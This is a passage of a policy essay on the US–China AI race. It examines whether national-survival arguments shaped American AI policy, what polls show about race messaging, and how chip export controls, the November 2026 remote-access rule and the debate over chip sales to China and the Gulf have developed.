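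Transformer accepts that some people who make the argument believe it. Someone who thinks AI will decide the fate of nations has good reason to work at an AI company, or invest in one, and will then profit from saying so. Support for a policy that would cost the speaker money would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic asked the government to build up the capacity to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which would cover its own models. It also wants tight controls on chips for China, but that is weaker evidence because such controls hold back its competitors.

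According to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later decided that it was a sales pitch.

### Permits, land, laboratories and the Pentagon

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI and calls unchallenged technological dominance a "national security imperative" (quoted in Common Dreams, *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*). This language doesn't describe what would happen to a country that lost, so it falls short of the survival claim. According to Transformer, the plan's main proposals are fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of AI infrastructure, pressure on states not to regulate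 AI, and more government purchases of AI, especially by the military.

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order on data-centre permits. For AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, he told agencies to find ways around long environmental reviews, offer financial support, and make suitable federal land available. He cited national security, prosperity and scientific leadership. Six months earlier, Biden had also cited national security when he ordered agencies to offer federal sites for AI data centres, but he had attached conditions on clean energy. Trump revoked that order. The shared concern about security may explain why both presidents offered land, but it can't explain why only Biden attached clean-energy conditions.

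In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission. He ordered the Energy Department to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, so that researchers could train AI models and use AI to speed up experiments. He compared the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. This overstates the similarity, because the Manhattan Project had an enormous budget and a single weapon to build, while the Genesis order depended on money that Congress had yet to appropriate and covered a range of scientific problems. A year earlier the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, but the Genesis order did not set one up.

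The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 goes further than the other texts in setting rules aside. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. He wanted the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of public release, and he created a board that could waive the department's requirements where they caused delay. He argued that speed would decide the military competition in AI. That is a claim about military advantage, yet it led to the kind of measure that securitization theory predicts. The Pentagon's decision a few weeks later to declare Anthropic, an American company, a threat to the military's supply chain was another such measure.

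Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, had already argued against this trade in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped build the first atomic bombs and later worked on civilian nuclear power. Starr was aware of the arms race with the Soviet Union, but he still thought society should decide how much danger it would tolerate before engineers judged whether a reactor was safe enough. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West say that today's AI companies invoke an arms race to skip this step and set the acceptable risk themselves. They also argue that unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure would weaken the country by giving an adversary more to exploit.

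Starr's limit applied to power stations, and armies have always accepted dangers that civilians would not. A commander might sensibly use an imperfect system to avoid losing a battle, but only if someone has estimated how imperfect it is. Hegseth's statement compares two risks without giving a figure for either, and 30 days after a model's public release is little time to produce one.

Oddly, these measures reduce the government's role in some ways and expand it in others. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) observes that the US government has moved towards state influence over the whole AI industry, mostly in the name of beating China, and that this brings American policy closer to the Chinese model.

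### Do race messages move the public?

Most Americans think US leadership in AI is at least somewhat important. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people for RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated its importance at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. In June 2026, 43% of the 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) called it extremely or very important, and another 34% called it somewhat important. Together, those Pew responses total 77%, close to RAND's 72%.

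RAND concluded that the public gives "a resounding yes" to the view that AI is a competition the country must win. This seems too strong. The highest answer on the scale was "critical to U.S. national interest", which is a much weaker claim than survival, and 37% chose it. Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI, while 12% think the United States is. If people believed that second place meant the end of the country, they would probably be more alarmed. RAND itself notes that an app from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded in America in January 2025.

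Support for American leadership in AI also does not imply support for deregulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority wanted stricter AI rules even if this might hand the lead to China, and among Republicans, more agreed than disagreed. The post does not give the size of the majority. An earlier survey by the same firm found that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, so they cared about the race but gave it lower priority than stricter rules. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March 2026 poll with a similar result, though a coalition of artists' groups campaigning on AI paid for the poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had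 done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much.

Polls alone can't show whether the China argument changed people's minds, so researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. *Artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) included such an experiment in a survey of 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article in which a National Security Council official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people. A comparison group read no article.

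GovAI's survey chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reports that the official's call to stay ahead made little difference. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more spending on military AI by 27%. Respondents weakly agreed both that America should invest more in military AI and that it should work with China to avoid an arms race. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people did not see the race and cooperation as opposites.

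This result does not show that race messages are ineffective. Both groups had read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more article with that message. It also took place years before ChatGPT, when few people had used an AI system they could talk to.

A later experiment suggests that short messages can change opinions on AI policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested 2,142 Americans and found that positive information about AI's effects on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. A message about China might do the same, but it appeals to fear instead of hope, and fear of the race can also turn people against it, as Musk's warning did in the earlier experiment. Change Research could fairly test the effect of mentioning China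 in its question by asking half the sample about stricter rules without mentioning China.

### Where the argument fails

Congress has refused the largest request that companies and their allies justified by the AI race with China. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that America would lose the arms race to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once it was clear that the ban lacked the votes to pass. In December Trump instead used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

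States have continued to legislate. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, paid for the site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law that makes leading developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law. CERRE describes both states' laws as broadly consistent with Biden's approach. The conflict with federal policy remains unresolved.

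The argument is even less persuasive to people who live near a proposed data centre. Gallup found in spring 2026 that 71% of Americans oppose building one in their area, according to Common Dreams. In Box Elder County, Utah, the businessman Kevin O'Leary wants to build a data centre that would use 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Many residents still oppose him, even though he has told his critics that anyone who wants China to take over American democracy should "just stop building data centers".

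Residents can oppose a nearby data centre without rejecting the survival claim. One data centre makes almost no difference to whether the United States stays ahead, but the people next to it bear all of its noise, its demand for water and its effect on the local grid. Someone could sincerely believe that the country needs a hundred data centres and still want them all built elsewhere. O'Leary's reply treats a choice about one site as a choice about the whole industry.

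State governments have similar reasons for caution. Texas welcomes data centres, but in June 2025 it passed a law letting its grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency to keep the power on in homes. A state politician who accepts the survival claim may have to explain a blackout, a risk that national officials who make the claim largely avoid.

### Did the claim cause the policy or only justify it?

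The survival claim caused a policy if officials would have acted differently without it. If they would have done the same thing and given another reason, the claim was only a justification. No one can observe what they would have done without the claim, but some kinds of evidence can help infer it.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1, a model whose quality surprised many Americans. David Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order had hampered American companies in a competitive race. But Trump had promised the repeal during the campaign, as Responsible Statecraft reported before he returned to office, so R1 can't have caused the decision and can only have been a justification for it. A more general fear of China may have influenced the promise, though he revoked many of Biden's other orders too.

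We can also compare a policy with what the threat would require, as Aaron Bartnick did when he complained about the halted wind farms. When officials leave out an effective measure that they dislike for other reasons, those reasons at least partly explain the policy. The China argument has also supported both Biden's restrictions on chip sales and the case Trump's advisers made for allowing them, so it can't by itself explain either choice.

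The survival claim is more likely to have had a real effect on the Pentagon's strategy. Without a rival, the department would gain no military advantage from haste and would have no reason to accept imperfect alignment. Even so, the cause may be ordinary military competition rather than fear for the nation's survival.

The survival claim can also affect the scale of a policy without changing its direction. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after the NSCAI had called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The commission's warnings may have contributed to the rise, but ChatGPT's release in the same period would have raised interest in AI anyway.

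Companies would have opposed regulation even without a rival in China. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the industry's dominant arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, and neither depends on a foreign rival. The China argument therefore has to be judged by what it adds to them.

Andreessen says that policymakers in Washington who start out in favour of regulating AI change their position when he brings up China, and end up wanting American companies to succeed. This is the most direct evidence that the survival claim changes policymakers' positions, but it comes from an investor describing his own influence, and politicians may agree with a wealthy visitor out of politeness. Researchers could check his account by sending congressional offices a briefing on an AI bill, adding a paragraph about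 China to half of the copies, and comparing how the members then vote.

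## Export controls that deny China advanced chips

A government that fears second place in AI can build faster at home or hold its rival back. Holding a rival back requires withholding something it cannot easily copy. Most ingredients of AI are hard to withhold, because researchers publish their methods and change jobs, and much of the training data is text that anyone can collect. That leaves compute. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes compute as one of the government's best levers.

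Officials can count chips, which have model numbers, prices and shipping records. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on them. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC partly worked around the lack of these machines in 2022, when it made 7-nanometre chips with older equipment by splitting each complex pattern into several simpler exposures, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. Huawei is reportedly testing its own extreme-ultraviolet prototype and aims for volume production by 2027.

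### Sullivan's case for the largest possible lead

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for export controls (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*). He said Washington had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ..."

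A sliding scale raises the limit on what a rival may buy as technology improves, so the rival stays about the same number of generations behind. Under a fixed limit, the rival falls further behind with every new generation unless it can make the chips itself.

Sullivan called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a "national security imperative", but he didn't say that the United States would lose its independence if it came second. Still, his aim for chips fits the survival claim better than the weaker ones. If AI leadership mainly brings wealth, a modest lead is enough, and American firms can spend what they earn from selling chips to China on research. But if the lead determines which country governs itself, a larger lead is always better and the lost sales hardly matter.

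*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, traces the policy to AI safety researchers who wanted to restrict compute so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. According to the essay, the focus narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to China and the fear that it would reach AGI first. Sullivan's speech does not mention AGI. He said Russia had resorted to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment after that year's sanctions, and concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time as well as prevent it from acquiring a particular technology.

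### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The first major rule came three weeks later, on 7 October 2022. It required licences to send China advanced computing chips and computers containing them. It also covered supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so the second limit was a reasonable way to identify chips for big data centres.

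It also let Nvidia keep selling to China. The company reduced the data-exchange speed of its A100 and H100 chips and sold the modified versions there as the A800 and H800. CSIS counts 790,000 of these, with confirmed sales to Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test and judged chips by their processing power, both in total and relative to their area. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, exporters also had to notify the government about some chips just below the limit, while chips for consumer uses such as gaming could qualify for an exemption. Nvidia responded with the slower H20, whose sale to China later divided the Trump administration.

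The 2023 rule closed a second gap. A Chinese company could have avoided the 2022 rule by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary, so BIS began to require a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026 because its retreat from a later rule had left the industry unsure whether the requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains.

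In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. This memory sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, and without it a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes that month's rules as intended to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its effort to build its own chip industry.

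Chinese companies could still use chips that others had bought legally in third countries. Smugglers could ship the chips to China, or data centres in those countries could rent out the chips' computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office, would have dealt with both by requiring licences worldwide. It sorted countries into tiers and capped the compute that most of them could import.

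The Diffusion Rule would also have restricted finished models by requiring licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. Without such a control, a laboratory could legally send abroad a model that a rival lacked the chips to train. Most of the rule's requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. In its November 2026 rule, BIS wrote that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and deleted the control on model weights.

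### How regulators measure a chip

The rules score chips by total processing performance, or TPP. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which counts as two operations. The score is:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them each second. Weighting by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it does less precise arithmetic.

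An H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many steps on numbers half as long. Since 2023, exporting a data-centre chip to China has required a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. Because the limit is fixed, the gap widens as chips improve. Nvidia's newer B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, more than seven times the limit.

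The November 2026 rule applies the same unit to whole data centres by adding up their chips' scores. Its threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which score 15,800 each. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that TechCrunch put the figure at about 750.

This is a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. CSIS estimates that GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train. If these were A100s, as is usually assumed, each had a TPP of about 5,000, for a total of about 125 million, roughly ten times the threshold. A Chinese company that rented just under the limit would therefore need about ten times as long to repeat the run with the same methods. If the roughly 100,000 chips in xAI's Memphis cluster were all H100s, their total would be about 130 times the threshold.

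Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't measure memory. The H200 has the same TPP score as the H100 but larger and faster memory, which makes it better at running models for users. A low TPP score can therefore understate how useful a chip is for running models.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre, usually by renting them. For years it looked like a legal way around the controls, because BIS had advised that providing computing power was not subject to the export rules, since the provider shipped nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Data centres there rented capacity to Chinese customers.

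The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips on 15 November 2026, filed it the next day and put it into force on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Separate data centres count as one if they share workloads.

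The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Brazil buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face export restrictions. Exporters must also find out who the data centre's customers are. According to National Law Review (2026), if the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

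These are licence requirements, and BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule's severity depends on how many it approves. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media. The exemption ends if the system generates anything new, which may be hard to enforce because the same chips can be used to rank videos and to train language models.

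BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because it sees a high risk of diversion from those countries. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports on the shipments, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence. It still needs one if the data centre serves Chinese companies above the threshold, because the remote-access duty has no exception for American operators, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) points out.

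Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries that need licences, with an exception for some preapproved entities. This requirement probably comes from another part of the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) reports that this part restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates.

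A third set of changes concerns companies that design chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centres, and BIS removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in China, one of the five countries or certain others. The changes also hurt some companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight says Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

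The rule may not survive a legal challenge in full. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale doubts that existing law allows everything in the rule. BIS also maintains that some of these rentals were already illegal because, in its view, the 2023 rule required a licence when a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data centre's compute. BIS wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable", and the agency's earlier advice on cloud services will make them harder to defend.

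BIS justifies the rule by citing ways China could use advanced models, such as to develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. These are military and intelligence dangers, and none amounts to the end of American self-government. The Cairo Review had argued against similar earlier controls on the grounds that no military-linked Chinese firm would send sensitive data to an overseas cloud. That may be right, but a civilian company could still train a model in Malaysia on ordinary text and send the weights to China, where the army could run the model on its own computers.

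### What the controls have done to China's compute

CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, or 24% of the two countries' total. China's share of the combined processing power would be lower because American chips are better on average. CSIS left out Chinese use of foreign clouds and smuggled chips because it found them too hard to quantify.

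About 2.7 million of the 4.6 million were chips that foreign companies, chiefly Nvidia, had adapted for China to comply with American limits, and another 1.9 million were Huawei's. Most of China's projected supply therefore came from sales that the rules permitted, though the halt to H20 sales in April 2025 may have reduced the actual number. It is difficult to say what a strict embargo would have done, because the United States never kept one in place for long. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips to China.

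Remote access has grown quickly. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that it could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia*. At those shares, rented chips would add first a third and then a half to the compute China has at home. The estimate is uncertain because neither the companies that rent out the chips nor their customers have much reason to publicise the business. But if it is roughly right, the November rule could deprive Chinese companies of more compute than many of the earlier changes to the chip limits did.

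There are no comparable figures for smuggling. CNAS said in 2025 that smuggling was eroding the American lead, but did not estimate how many chips had got through. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of helping to divert Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department has drawn criticism for not adding the company to its trade blacklist. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to import. This is one person's research, and it leaves open whether the companies smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, which matters because a licence rule can stop rentals but cannot reach chips that have already been smuggled.

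Chinese developers have said that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He may have hoped for sympathy or state support, but companies rarely volunteer a weakness to their customers. DeepSeek now plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with a target of 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and would have to rewrite and retest much of their code to stop using it.

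### Do the controls work?

The best argument for the controls is that China would have had more compute without them. It has capable engineers and plenty of electricity, so with free access to chips it could probably have built data centres on an American scale. Its companies rent chips in Malaysia and buy deliberately weakened ones, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get all the chips they wanted at home. CNAS notes that, beyond training, a country with more compute can serve more users and run more of the experiments that lead to better methods, and it thinks these advantages reinforce each other.

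CSIS adds that the controls should hurt China more as models grow. It cites estimates that training one frontier model could take millions of chips by 2030. A company can gather 100,000 chips from old stock, smugglers and domestic factories, but gathering millions this way is much harder.

CSIS also gives the strongest reason to doubt this. China's ability to match the best American model depends much more on having enough chips in one laboratory than on the national total. A cluster of 100,000 chips would use about 2% of China's projected 4.6 million, and one of 500,000 would use about 11%. CSIS concludes that China could match current American training runs and perhaps keep up for some time.

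These percentages understate the difficulty, because many of China's chips are weak. An H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, so it takes some 670,000 of them to equal 100,000 H100s in raw processing power. China's H800s would be a better starting point, because they process about as fast as H100s. Either way, the government or a very rich company would have to take the chips from their current users.

Better training methods also weaken the controls. CNAS reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a follower that learns the same methods could reproduce the leader's model in about 13 months with a third of the compute the leader had, or about 27 months with a tenth, even if it never gets another chip. The actual lag has sometimes been much shorter. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1's release,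 though DeepSeek may have learned from o1's outputs. CNAS expected the gap in capabilities to widen as the controls took hold. The rough estimates available in 2026 don't show it widening, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was widely seen as a step towards closing the gap.

The controls also have drawbacks. The Cairo Review estimates the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and says the controls have blocked progress on international rules for AI safety. They have also prompted Chinese countermeasures and given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei. Someone who believes national survival depends on leading in AI could accept these drawbacks, but only if the controls produce a lead large enough to matter.

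How much the controls matter depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within the next year or two, China may still be able to gather enough chips for one competitive laboratory. If it arrives well after 2030, China may be making good chips of its own. The controls would make the most difference in between, when a frontier model takes millions of chips and China cannot yet produce them. Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive while China is still behind in chip production, which is why he wants the controls kept tight. But much of the benefit would depend on closing China's remaining routes to advanced chips, including renting them, and the first explicit limit on renting to take effect came four years after Sullivan's speech.

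## Selling chips abroad for the same reason

Some people who say that America must win want to sell China more chips. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "America must win the global AI competition". His guiding principle, according to *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), is that the country does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He wants Americans to get the newest chips first and to have the most of them. He also wants American companies to compete for customers everywhere, including China, within some national security limits.

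### The argument for dependence

The sellers argue that if Chinese companies cannot buy AI chips from Nvidia, they will buy them from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips and whose software will improve as more programmers use it. Huawei could eventually sell both to the rest of the world. Huang said on an earnings call in 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). But if Chinese developers keep writing for Nvidia's CUDA software, switching will be expensive, and Washington will be able to threaten to cut off their access to Nvidia's products.

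David Sacks led the White House camp that favoured sales. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), this camp saw export controls as largely ineffective and a waste of earnings. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stated the aim most crudely, saying the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning its chips, data storage and models.

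Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was "effectively closed" to American industry. The argument also quickly became respectable. In March 2025, when the administration asked for comments on its AI plan, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World. By September, industry leaders were openly arguing for exports.

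### The H20 ban and its reversal

The administration blocked sales of the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, in April 2025. In July it reversed the decision after Huang lobbied Trump in person. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested to Lutnick, calling the reversal "a strategic misstep".

In August Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that other industries might follow and said the money would help pay down the national debt, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent* (2025). He also made the sellers' strategic case, saying he did not want Huawei to build a digital version of the Belt and Road, or Chinese standards to take hold even inside China, as 조 reported in *美 재무 "엔비디아가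 내는 수출세, 다른 기업으로 확대 가능"*. Eight months later he made his "game over" remark, so a person can evidently be alarmed about the race and still support chip sales.

The 15% share is hard to justify on either side's reasoning, because a payment to the Treasury doesn't make H20s safer if they endanger the country, and the government should not tax the sales if they strengthen it. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, accused the administration of gambling with national security to raise revenue.

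### The H200 and the gap between approvals and shipments

In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. The H200 has about six and a half times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The government was to receive 25% of the profits, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*, though other reports describe the payment as a 25% fee.

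The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the terms into its rule of 15 January 2026. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second became eligible for case-by-case review, which includes the H200 but not the B200. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the United States.

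The testing requirement may also explain how the government gets its money. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips with similar specifications, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing, and it can incur the duty on entry.

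BIS said the rule was needed to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Jake Sullivan had given a similar reason in 2022 for holding such chips back. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, added that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing that week that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

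House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported on 19 November that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The decisions covered December 2025 to May 2026, and the approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms. If every approved chip were an H200, together they would have about as much raw processing power as 5.8 million H20s. They would also be enough for eight clusters of 100,000 chips, each about the size of xAI's in Memphis.

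Hardly any of these chips arrived. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a Commerce official testified on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. None had been delivered by May. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours tight controls, responded with *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026). Whether limited sales pose a serious risk depends on how many chips are sold and who gets them, and Kessler did not disclose the number.

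By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which restricted purchases of some H200s that Washington had licensed, according to an August filing by Nvidia. In November Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China. It still made $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Large H200 sales never happened, so the policy offers little evidence about what they would do.

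### American systems for the Gulf and other allies

The case for dependence is stronger in countries that are not rivals, because American chips can replace Chinese ones there without giving China any compute. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Phenomenal World, offered American hardware and services to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The same day, Trump signed an order directing the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer complete packages abroad, from chips and data storage to models and applications, with help from government lenders.

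The Gulf states were early customers. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to the region, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. That November, Microsoft received a licence to ship chips to the Emirates, including Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB300, according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says NVIDIA's Blackwell Chips May Qualify For China Export* (2025). The Commerce Department also authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The GB300 is better than any chip Washington has agreed to sell to China.

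How much business these deals take from Huawei depends on how many chips it could have supplied instead. It may have few to spare, because Chinese companies are short of chips. Selling chips to an ally can also help China if the data centre that buys them rents them to Chinese customers. The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses this problem.

Customers may not like dependence either. Phenomenal World argues that developing countries are being offered leased access to AI platforms, with little of the know-how that once let buyers of foreign technology build their own industries. A government that agrees has reason to keep a second supplier, even an inferior one.

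### Where deniers and sellers disagree

The case for selling chips depends heavily on how soon powerful AI will arrive, because buyers take years to become dependent on a supplier but can use the chips immediately. If Amodei is right that powerful AI is probably a year or two away, chips sold now would go into the most important training runs, and any leverage over Chinese developers would come too late. If it is decades away, supplying the world's data centres may matter more than a temporary lead in models. Sriram Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI is therefore consistent with the White House's support for sales. Recent progress in models weakens both his dismissal and the case for sales, though nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive.

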